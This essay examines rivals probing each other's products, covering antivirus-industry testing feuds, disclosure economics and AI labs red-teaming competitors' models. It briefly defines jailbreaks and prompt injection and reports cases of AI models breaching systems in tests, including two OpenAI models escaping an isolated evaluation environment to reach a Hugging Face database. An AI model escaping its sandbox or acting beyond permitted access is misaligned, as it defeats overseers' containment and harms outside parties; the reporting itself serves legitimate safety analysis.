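# Competitors as security researchers: what happens when AI companies look for flaws in each other's products

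## Why a company looks for flaws in a rival's product

In February 2018 Google published details of a security flaw in Edge, the Microsoft browser that competed with Google's Chrome, before Microsoft had fixed it. Google had reported the flaw privately on 17 November 2017 and given Microsoft 90 days to fix it, but Microsoft needed longer, according to Naked Security's *Google drops new Edge zero-day as Microsoft misses 90-day deadline* (2018).

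Competitor-driven research is work by one company to find security or safety flaws in a rival's product. Antivirus and browser makers have done it for many years, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now do it too. In *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* (2017), on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the threat of publication makes companies fix their products, but wondered what "competitive pressure" there was on Google's team to find embarrassing flaws in competitors' products. Such pressure, if it exists, could make the public safer because somebody is looking for flaws, but it could also bias what researchers look for and what they publish. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public testing exercises, points out that the people able to run expert tests of AI models at scale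 mostly work for AI companies. The question is therefore somewhat urgent for AI, because a lab's competitors are among the few who could check its work.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its maker or user did not permit. The maker is called the vendor, and whoever discovers the flaw is called the finder. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. The Edge flaw was still a zero-day when Google published it.

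*Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes three options for someone who finds a flaw. The finder can publish everything immediately, or keep the flaw secret, perhaps to sell it. The third option is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, so that the vendor has time to make a fix. Google's 90-day limit was a disclosure deadline, a fixed date on which the finder publishes whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

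A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its products have ordinary software vulnerabilities and ones specific to AI. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. The US standards agency NIST lists this attack as indirect prompt injection in a taxonomy that the OECD summarises.

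A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could enable harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for tests that put a hazardous request to the model in plain form. Its jailbreak evaluation measures whether the model's behaviour gets worse when the tester disguises the request. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, which matters when a lab publishes a single number about a competitor.

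### A public good with a private reward

*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) explains that any number of people can use knowledge of a vulnerability at once, and that its price in the legal market drops to zero once the vendor has released a fix and the details are public. Everyone who runs the product is then safer, including those who paid nothing. Economists call such a thing a public good, and expect people to provide too little of it if left to themselves. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, applies the idea to computer systems and describes the free rider problem: when reliability depends on the efforts of many people, each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

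Silfversten and colleagues found several reasons why a vendor will spend less on security than the public would like. A vendor pays for fixes but rarely for the damage that attacks do to others. Customers cannot judge claims about security, so they will not pay more for a safer product, and releasing a product early is often more profitable than taking care over its security. Attackers do not have these disincentives, because they keep the gains from the flaws they find. In the game-theoretic model of *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), people who look for flaws to get them fixed generally gain less from success than people who mean to exploit them, so they are less willing to pay for the search.

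Vendors have tried to close the gap with bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws. These payments are small. On Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, the 2018 average was $781 overall and $1,200 for the most severe class of flaw. Silfversten and colleagues concluded that most finders do the work chiefly for the technical challenge and to prove their ability against their peers.

All this assumes that finding flaws does some good. Eric Rescorla questioned that assumption in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, because removing one flaw from a product that has very many may change little.

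A company that finds a flaw in a rival's product can gain a reward that a disinterested finder cannot, because customers who cannot assess a product's security themselves can still read that a competitor broke it. There is evidence that firms benefit from publicising bad news about rivals. In *Negative peer disclosure*, Cao, Fang and Lei (2021) found that when firms publicised adverse news about others in their industry on social media, their own share prices beat the market and the industry by 1.6 to 1.7 percent over two days. Firms publicised such news more when they competed more closely and used more similar technology. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures*, Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans (2024) found that firms that judge their chief executives by share performance relative to peers routinely released information that lowered the peers' share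 prices. Those prices did not recover, which suggests that the information was accurate.

Neither study is about searching for flaws. The firms that Cao and colleagues describe were largely passing on news reports, which takes almost no effort, whereas finding a zero-day can take a skilled team months. So the reward exists, but a search is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds its cost.

### An invented example

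The figures that follow are invented. Companies A and B sell competing AI assistants, each with a million customers. B's assistant has a flaw. Attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding and using it within a year, which would cause $40 million in damage. The expected harm is $2 million, or $2 per customer. Finding the flaw costs $200,000 in specialists' time, including searches that find nothing.

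The public would be better off if someone looked. But no customer will spend $200,000 to avoid a $2 loss, and an outside researcher could hope for a bounty of perhaps $5,000. If a twentieth of the expected harm comes back to B in refunds and lost business, B expects to lose $100,000, which is half the cost of the search, so it does not look either.

If A finds the flaw and publishes it, 3,000 of B's customers switch to A, and each brings A $100 in profit. A also gains a reputation for expertise, which it values at $60,000. Its total gain is $360,000 against a cost of $200,000, so A searches although nobody else would. B's customers then get a repair that none of them would have paid for.

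A searches when its gain in sales and reputation exceeds the cost. The expected harm does not enter into that decision at all. In the case above the two happened to point the same way, but they need not:

| The flaw | Expected harm | Cost of search | A's gain | Does A search? | Is the search worth its cost to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In B's product only, and easy to explain | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 | Yes | Yes |
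| In both products | $4,000,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | No | Yes |
| In B's product only, grave but too technical for the press | $10,000,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | No | Yes |
| In B's product only, embarrassing and nearly harmless | $50,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 | Yes | No |

A's gain also doesn't reflect the added harm from publishing before B has a fix. Suppose publishing early raises the chance of an attack from 5 to 20 percent. The expected harm then rises from $2 million to $8 million, but A still collects its $360,000.

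In real cases, the search may become cheaper than in the example. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that AI models have already removed the need for scarce expertise in finding exploitable flaws. If the search cost $4,000, both the bounty hunter and B would do it, so it would happen even without A's special motive. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026), so people who are not a frontier lab's competitors can already find flaws in its systems.

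The other change is that A may suffer from B's flaws. People reach Google's services through other companies' browsers, and one reader replied to Schneier's post that a browser flaw could expose the passwords to Google accounts. If a tenth of the harm in the example fell on A, the grave but technical flaw would cost A $1 million, and A would look for it after all. Commercial motive therefore probably distorts Google's work on browsers less than a lab's work on a competing model, because the lab's own business seldom depends on that model.

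### Four predictions

*Rivals will neglect shared flaws.* A flaw in both products gives the finder no relative advantage, and publishing it draws attention to the same flaw in the finder's product. Fang, who co-wrote the social media study, warns in Discovery at Carlson's *The Risks and Rewards of Negative Peer Disclosures* that firms which publicise a competitor's trouble should expect closer scrutiny themselves, and that the tactic can backfire if they later have the same problem. A company that has quietly fixed its own product is an exception, since the flaw is then no longer shared. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes a recent case that loosely fits the prediction. Irregular, a testing firm, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as one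 issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately. No competitor saw the common problem. The fit is loose because Irregular had run the tests, and the competitors had no comparable view of one another.

*Rivals will prefer flaws that embarrass to flaws that do harm.* The Edge flaw let an attacker past a second line of defence, so it was useful only to someone who had already broken through the first. NDTV judged it unlikely to affect many people, given Edge's small market share, but still embarrassing for Microsoft. Embarrassing an AI company is easy, because one shocking answer from its model makes a headline, but showing harm is much harder. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, stop once the output appears, and testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary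 web search. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that current test suites are large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

But the whole field has these weaknesses, including labs that test their own models. A competitor that stops testing once it gets an ugly answer may only be doing what everyone does. Detecting a commercial motive requires a baseline of what people with no stake in the market find in the same products. Another of Schneier's readers proposed doing this for browsers by counting the flaws that people outside Google had reported in Internet Explorer and comparing them with the flaws reported in other browsers over the same period.

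*Rivals will publish more readily than they report privately.* If A tells B about the flaw and B fixes it without telling anyone, A has spent $200,000 on improving a competitor's product. Coordinated disclosure is easier for a competitor to accept because it ends in publication, but the finder has little reason to extend the deadline. This prediction is the hardest to test fairly, because private reports that never become public can't be counted, and the visible cases will therefore always seem to confirm it.

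*Rivals will miss whatever the other company has not released.* Zrahia argues that what finders discover depends on their number, their skill and their access to the product. A competitor usually has about the same access as a paying customer. It cannot see the flaws that a vendor has found, rated and decided to ship with, which are Sistany's main concern. It also cannot see an unreleased model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models in an internal evaluation, running without the filters that normally block risky cyber activity, had escaped from their isolated test environment and reached a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No competitor could have foreseen this by testing OpenAI's public products. This prediction is the safest of the four because it hardly depends on motive, since a charity with the same access would miss the same things.

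### Three forms

How strongly the predictions apply depends on the arrangement under which a company does the work. In a unilateral investigation, the company picks a competitor's product, examines it without any agreement, and decides alone what to publish and when. Only its conscience and fear of retaliation restrain the motive.

A standing team studies everyone's products all year round. The best-known example is Google's Project Zero, which found the Edge flaw. It gives every vendor the same 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, as Silicon UK's *Google Publishes Unpatched Flaw In Microsoft Edge Browser* describes. With a fixed deadline, Google gives up some of its power to favour or punish particular vendors. Naked Security noted that nobody can accuse Google of allowing one company more time than another, but also that a vendor that has tried hard and just missed the date fares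 no better than one that never cared. The deadline settles only when the team publishes. The team still chooses which products to study, and that choice could reflect a preference for embarrassing flaws or a neglect of shared ones.

Reciprocal testing is an agreement under which two companies evaluate each other's models and publish the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The agreement can give each company more access than a customer has, which makes unreleased products easier to test. But a company that publishes a harsh finding can expect one in return, so both may come to prefer selective disclosure, in which they publish the findings that serve them and withhold or never seek the others.

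## Antivirus companies test and accuse one another, 1999 to 2019

A computer whose antivirus program has stopped every attack looks the same as one that nobody has attacked, and often the same as one with a quiet infection that the program missed. Customers do notice when the program treats a harmless file as malicious (a false positive), because something they need stops working. But to find out what the program misses, they would have to gather fresh malware, check that each sample is harmful, and run it under realistic conditions. In SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, John Shaw of the antivirus maker Sophos calls such a test close to impossible for a single customer, even one with unlimited time.

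Customers cannot see how an antivirus vendor works. Boris Sharov, who ran the Russian antivirus firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that a good antivirus product is two products, the one customers buy and the staff, machines and databases the vendor uses to examine incoming files. He said some firms with large market shares had never spent much on the second. A published ranking or a rival's accusation may therefore be the only evidence a buyer has, and vendors have fought hard over both.

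### A licence that forbade reviews

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, printed a clause on its disks and download page that forbade customers to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls (programs that filter network traffic), including the company's Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked for permission and been refused. It published the comparison anyway, Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested by quoting the clause, according to the New York court's ruling in *People v. Network Associates, Inc.*

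The protest led New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, to investigate and then sue. Network Associates replied that it had never withheld consent or enforced the clause, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal in 1999. It also said that other software companies used similar terms, and that since July 2001 it had only asked testers to check that they had the current version. Spitzer's office produced a licence printed in September 2001 that still restricted the publication of benchmarks.

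In January 2003 the court ruled against the company on a narrow ground. The clause referred to "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement contained no ban on reviews. The court found this deceptive because a customer who read both could conclude that some law outside the contract forbade reviews. It prohibited the clause and ordered the company to warn the attorney general 30 days before restricting reviews again. It also ordered a count of the copies sold with the clause, because Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents per copy. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out that the court called the clause unenforceable without explaining why. A vendor that wrote the same ban plainly into its licence might therefore escape the ruling, and security companies still had such bans in their terms more than a decade later.

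### Kaspersky labels ten harmless files

Vendors could also do well in tests by copying other vendors' verdicts instead of analysing files themselves. Cheap tests at the time ran hundreds of thousands of stored files past each product. Testers could check only some of the files by hand, and judged the rest partly by how many products flagged them. If ten vendors wrongly flagged a clean file, an eleventh that correctly left it alone would appear to have missed a threat. Copying therefore took less work than analysis and could also earn a higher score.

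Copying was easy because of VirusTotal, a website that runs any uploaded file through many companies' scanners and passes samples and results to antivirus firms. To demonstrate the copying, a German computer magazine got the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for a clean file. The magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners there flagged it.

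Kaspersky repeated the experiment on a larger scale and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, set its own product to label ten of them malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. According to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten labelled files after ten days. Kaspersky conceded that in some cases over-sensitive scanners had probably flagged the files without copying anyone. The ten unlabelled files could have shown how often that happened, since there was no verdict on them to copy, but its account gives no result for them.

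ESET, a competitor whose product had flagged none of the files, objected within days. It wrote in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that one had merely called them suspicious, and only in its online scanner. At least two products had also reportedly begun to flag a trivial program that someone else had made with the same programming tool as Kaspersky's harmless files, and ESET raised the possibility that the experiment had caused this.

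Kaspersky said that it wanted to discredit bad tests, not other vendors, and admitted that other vendors' verdicts had influenced its own detections too. It had therefore publicised a flaw it shared with its rivals, which a company would normally have reason to leave alone. But in the demonstration, everyone had followed Kaspersky's verdicts. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* complained that journalists left with the message that vendors copied one another and "mostly us", meaning Kaspersky. Panda responded that a false alarm about one of its own harmless test files had also spread, and said that Kaspersky was not immune.

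Kaspersky and ESET then published a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, on Securelist. They agreed that reviewers should use smaller sets of properly checked samples, and that a less controversial demonstration would have got much less press attention. The second point is a fair defence of the publicity. However, the statement was about how reviewers should test, and the vendors who had copied the labels could continue to do so.

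### The same trick as sabotage

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly inducing false positives in rivals' products for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said Kaspersky engineers took an important file found on many PCs, inserted malicious code and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's system would flag the altered file. If the original looked similar enough, the system would flag the original too, and delete or disable a file its customers needed.

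Somebody did attack antivirus companies this way. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's antimalware research, traced the error to a doctored copy of that software, and his team went on to find thousands of other altered files. AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for about four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the former employees declined to describe any particular attack in detail.

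Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied that it had ever run a secret campaign against competitors, and called such conduct unethical, dishonest and illegal. Its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that the company had itself been a victim. In November 2012, its products had wrongly flagged files from the Steam gaming platform and two other services after an unknown party circulated doctored versions of them. Affected companies met privately in 2013 to share information. They considered whether another antivirus vendor or a malware author trying to learn how to avoid detection might be responsible, but they couldn't identify anyone.

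Reuters then obtained emails attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows* quotes one from July 2009 about AVG: "More and more I get the desire to smack them with their falses." Kaspersky's company replied that the emails might not be legitimate. If they are real, they show that he wanted to attack AVG, but not that anyone did.

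Another email mentions an earlier success in China in 2002 and 2003. A former employee identified the target as Jiangmin, then one of the country's biggest antivirus companies. An anonymous Chinese expert who had worked with both firms said that Jiangmin copied Kaspersky's detections, so Kaspersky planted false ones that caused problems on Jiangmin's customers' computers.

If that account is true, Kaspersky had used the method of its 2010 experiment to attack rivals seven years earlier. In both cases it labelled clean files as malicious and waited for rivals to copy the label. The files in the 2010 experiment were of no use to anybody, and Kaspersky announced what it had done and gave the samples to journalists. Kaspersky told no one about the alleged Chinese campaign, in which the false detections affected customers' machines. An outsider who saw only the false label appear in a rival's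 product could not have told whether it came from an experiment or an attack.

Dr.Web made the point with less risk in its own experiment. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that his company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later about half of all antivirus products did, though Dr.Web had never labelled them malicious. He added that a vendor that analyses every file itself cannot be fooled this way. That is true for clean files falsely labelled malicious, but such analysis would not have protected Microsoft, because the doctored printer file really did contain bad code.

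The attacks seem to have improved products more than the experiments did. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he wanted to fix the industry's systems, which "were based on trust". AVG built filters for bad samples, and Kaspersky changed its detection algorithms. Security executives told Reuters that false positives were much less of a problem by 2015, partly because vendors had become slower to accept a competitor's verdict. But the attacks disabled users' software, and the 2010 experiment had already offered much the same lesson with little harm.

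The copying continued. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues later rescanned about 14,000 files every day for more than a year and looked for products that changed their verdicts to match others. They found that the practice was widespread, according to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022).

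### Cylance picks its battles

By 2016 newer companies such as Cylance and CrowdStrike were selling products that relied on machine learning and telling buyers that the older vendors' methods were obsolete. Cylance toured with a demonstration in which its product beat competitors on stage. Sophos (2016) accused it of rigging the contest. Sophos said that a customer at an event in Las Vegas found that Cylance had switched off protections that Sophos's product has on by default, and that Sophos won when Cylance reran the test with them on. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reports that Cylance's founder, Ryan Permeh, dismissed the claims as a waste of everyone's time.

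Sophos also posted a video of its own comparison. By its account, Cylance then threatened "retribution" against the reseller that had supplied the software, and Sophos took the video down to protect the reseller. In one post, Sophos complained that Cylance would not sell it a licence and that Cylance's demonstrations broke the licences of the products they used, so each company could object to the other's tests on licensing grounds.

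Independent testers also had trouble getting access to products. AV-Comparatives' *Product Comparative Test* (2016), produced with the laboratory MRG Effitas, describes failed attempts to buy Cylance's product through dealers in Italy and Austria before a third party provided access. Panda's technical director told SecurityWeek that the company had offered to pay for an independent test that would include the newer vendors' products, but that none of those vendors would take part.

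The results that did appear depended heavily on who was promoting them. Symantec advertised one comparison, and Barker (2017), in *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes*, reported another that Cylance had won:

| Tester and date | Who benefited | Cylance's score | Rivals' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRG Effitas, June 2016, at Sophos's request | Sophos | 91% | 97% (Sophos) |
| AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, 2016 | Symantec | 92% | 100% (Symantec) |
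| AV-TEST, reported February 2017 | Cylance | over 97% | 42% (average of five, including Sophos and Symantec) |

Cylance's score hardly changes, so nearly all of the difference comes from its rivals' scores. The rivals' products presumably did not get so much worse within a year. More likely, the last test used malware or conditions that suited Cylance, while the earlier ones suited products that recognise threats already in circulation. All three results may be accurate, but the result a buyer saw would have depended mostly on which vendor had contacted them.

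Cylance also gave prospective customers malware so they could run their own tests. In one test, its product caught all 48 samples and its competitors missed some. The engineer who ran the test grew suspicious, and seven of the samples turned out not to be malware. Cylance said it altered known malware so that other products would not recognise it, and that this sometimes broke the program. It denied supplying harmless files on purpose, as SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* reports. The harmless files helped Cylance either way, because a competitor that correctly ignored one appeared to have missed a threat. Kaspersky had demonstrated the same fault in testing seven years earlier.

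One change that came out of these years was VirusTotal's May 2016 rule that companies taking other vendors' results from it must contribute their own scanner. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) also told vendors not to copy verdicts without checking them, and banned using VirusTotal's results to compare products. New scanners needed a certificate or an independent review that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. VirusTotal added CrowdStrike's scanner that August. Cylance's followed in July 2017, and VirusTotal named the testing company NSS Labs as its reviewer.

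### NSS Labs in court

NSS Labs had by then fought CrowdStrike in court. CrowdStrike hired NSS in April 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, then rejected the results as inaccurate. NSS then decided to include Falcon in a public comparison and got the software through another firm, Constellation, although CrowdStrike's terms barred customers from "any competitive analysis". CrowdStrike asked a federal court on 10 February 2017 to stop NSS from presenting its report at a large security conference four days later.

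In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused CrowdStrike's request. The judge found no sign that NSS had used confidential material from the private tests, and reasoned that if anyone had broken the terms, it was Constellation. The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law that voids form-contract clauses that forbid people to assess a product's performance. The judge thought that CrowdStrike could rebut the report in public if it was wrong, and that buyers would learn from the exchange how far to trust NSS.

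NSS Labs ranked CrowdStrike's Falcon 12th of 13 products and advised caution. Cylance came third and issued a press release about it, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. ChannelWeb's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report* says CrowdStrike responded that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features had been switched off. In May 2019 NSS retracted the results as part of a confidential settlement. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS admitted the test was inaccurate, and TechTarget adds that it apologised.

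The judge had weighed the harm of suppressing "likely true" data, some of which turned out to be wrong. The ruling may still be right, because if vendors could block every report they disputed, buyers would have only advertising to rely on. But public rebuttal worked badly as a remedy. The correction came more than two years late, long after Cylance had been able to use its third-place ranking, and the judge noted in the ruling that the public has little interest in how well old products worked.

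In September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which had more vendors than testers as members. That May, AMTSO had adopted a standard under which testers disclose their test plans to vendors in advance. NSS argued that this let vendors prepare their products for the test. It also alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott any tester who ignored the standard and to ban comparative testing in their licences.

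A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in August 2019. *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* notes that the standard was voluntary and that ESET, one of the alleged conspirators, had voted against it. According to TechTarget, NSS had also failed to show how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. The judge allowed NSS to amend its complaint, but NSS Labs (2019) announced on 3 December that it was dropping the case. No court therefore decided whether showing vendors the test plan beforehand makes a test fairer or only easier to pass.

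## Economists measure disclosure and competition, 2004 to 2020

Eric Rescorla doubted that users gain when somebody finds and reports a weakness, which none of the antivirus companies had questioned when they fought over who could test a product fairly. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, which he presented to a workshop of security economists in 2004, he asked whether the effort put into finding vulnerabilities had made software measurably safer, and he found little sign that it had.

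### Rescorla's case against finding flaws

Publishing a flaw has a cost even when a fix comes with it. Many users take months to install fixes, and until they do, attackers who had never heard of the flaw can use it against them. Silence does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. The attacker would then exploit it in secret until somebody noticed, after which the vendor would publish a fix and the usual public attacks would follow. Let p be the chance of such a rediscovery, C_priv the damage from the secret attacks and C_pub the damage from the public ones. Publishing lowers the expected damage only when

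p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

In a hypothetical case where the public attacks would cost $100,000 and the secret ones $25,000, publishing pays only if p is above 80 percent.

The size of p depends on how many flaws the product contains. Two people searching a program will often find the same flaw if it has ten, but rarely if it has ten thousand. Nobody can count the flaws that remain, so Rescorla tested whether finders discovered fewer flaws in a release as it aged, as they should if they were using up a limited stock. He used ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery showed no significant decline. He also grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software, and of the four years he examined, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which exaggerates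 any decline, finders still needed about two and a half years to find half of them.

Rescorla added that later harm is better than immediate harm. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, and future harm was discounted at only 3 percent a year, publishing a flaw would be worthwhile only if the flaw did 12 percent more damage when an attacker found it first than when a well-meaning finder published it. At a discount rate of 12 percent, the difference would have to be 52 percent. He thought such differences unlikely, because attackers who use a flaw widely soon reveal it.

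His conclusion was fairly modest. The data were poor. He exempted research into new kinds of flaws and wanted to move only some of the effort from finding flaws to installing fixes faster. He also remarked that finders can profit from publicity whether or not the public gains anything.

### The replies

When *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* came up on a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied the question enough. In response to the paper, Damien Miller said that a developer who learns of one flaw can search the code for similar ones, often with little extra work, so a single report may lead to many fixes.

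A year later Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, looked for actual rediscoveries. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit two or three people with the same flaw, and he checked whether they had worked independently. He reports in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that at least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7 percent) for which Microsoft credited anybody between 2002 and 2004. The figure covers only the time Microsoft spent preparing each fix, usually less than three months, so the true rate is probably higher. But everyone he counted was reporting flaws, and attackers may look in different places.

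The research organisation RAND later estimated a lower rate of rediscovery. According to its press release, which the security firm Flashpoint quotes, zero-days stay secret for 6.9 years on average, and the chance that someone else finds a given one is about 5.7 percent a year. Flaws that stay secret for years are presumably harder to find than the ones people reported to Microsoft, which may explain the difference. At RAND's rate, about a third of such flaws would be found again within 6.9 years. Under Rescorla's inequality, publishing would then be worthwhile only if the secret attacks did at least twice as much damage as the public ones.

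Later data count against him more clearly on whether the stock of flaws shrinks. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed fifteen versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting fewer flaws in its original code over time. The decline was slow, and 62 percent of the reported flaws were already there when the study period began. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. A falling count could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment had no way to correct for that in his first study of OpenBSD.

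Rescorla's argument also depends on slow patching, and patching is still slow. Sistany quotes Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in a catalogue of those already under attack, down from 38 percent the year before. But Rescorla expected automatic updates to make disclosure more worthwhile. Attackers have much less time to exploit a published flaw in a browser that updates itself, or in an AI assistant that runs on its developer's servers, provided that the developer has a fix ready to install.

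### Publication and patching speed

Some defenders of disclosure argue that embarrassment pushes vendors to write more secure software. Rescorla left this out of his calculation because he knew of no good data on it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested a narrower claim, that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. They combined records from SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between vendors and the people who find flaws. Publication made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and immediate publication made the patch arrive almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also patched severe flaws and those handled by CERT/CC faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) again found that publication speeds up patches, according to the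 literature review in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026).

The effect of public disclosure on patching speed is hard to isolate, because finders choose which flaws to make public. The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data that Arora and colleagues had released, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. The post attributes this to finders reporting the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealing with those first. After adjusting for severity, it concluded that patches for privately reported flaws take 35 percent longer.

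That looks like a misreading of the model, which estimates the rate at which patches arrive. A positive figure for private reports therefore means faster patches, just as the positive figure for severity means that vendors fix severe flaws sooner. Read this way, the reanalysis does not confirm what Arora and colleagues found. It is also too rough to overturn their result, since the model explains little of the variation in patching times and the post's effects are averaged by a method described there as "hand waving".

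Publishing a flaw may speed up the patch, but it also tells attackers where to look, so economists have tried to work out the best time to publish. Ozment summarises two models. In one, by Arora, Telang and Xu, vendors without a deadline patch too slowly, and the public does best if a coordinator publishes somewhat sooner than the vendor would like. In the other, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, no single deadline suits every flaw, because the best date depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and who uses the product. A uniform limit like Google's 90 days will therefore be too long for some flaws and too short for others.

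These models assume a coordinator who wants what is best for the public. Kannan and Telang (2005) compared a public body like CERT/CC with an unregulated, profit-seeking company that trades in vulnerability information. They showed that the company can leave society worse off because it has an incentive to leak what it knows, as Gal-Or and colleagues describe. A competitor that gains from publishing a flaw before a fix exists poses a similar problem.

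Tang and Whinston (2020) used a field quasi-experiment, a test in real conditions without full random assignment, to examine what happened when negligent organisations appeared on a public, ranked list. They report that the listing reduced negligence in security and had measurable effects on firms that were not on the list, presumably because those firms worried that they might appear on it later. Other firms have no such worry when a company publishes only about its main competitor, so a competitor would probably have to rank the whole industry to get the same result.

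### Do more competitors make a vendor faster?

Several vendors often have the same flaw, for instance because they all use the same piece of code. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used data on such flaws from 2000 to 2003 to measure how a vendor's patching time changed with the number of other vendors affected. Vendors patched faster when more of their direct competitors shared the flaw, and the presence of vendors from other markets also affected patching time.

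Vendors from other markets aren't competing for the same customers, so fear of losing customers cannot easily explain their effect. A likelier explanation is that the first vendor to patch reveals the flaw to attackers, and the others then have to hurry. If so, part of what looks like competition in this study is really disclosure. Still, Lin, Hassan and Adams found that when a flaw affected several vendors' products, the median gap between the first vendor's patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year.

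Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Jo studied browsers, which are free to users and earn their money from search advertising, so their makers compete on quality instead of price. In Jo's model, each browser maker picks a level of security, and users who are willing to switch divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security. With n equally placed browser makers, each one chooses the level

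s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue per user, and φ sets the cost of security. Going from two browser makers to four lowers each one's security by about 13 percent, because the same spending now wins over fewer users. If half of all users never switch, security is about 29 percent lower than if everyone might. A monopolist spends nothing at all, since its users have nowhere else to go.

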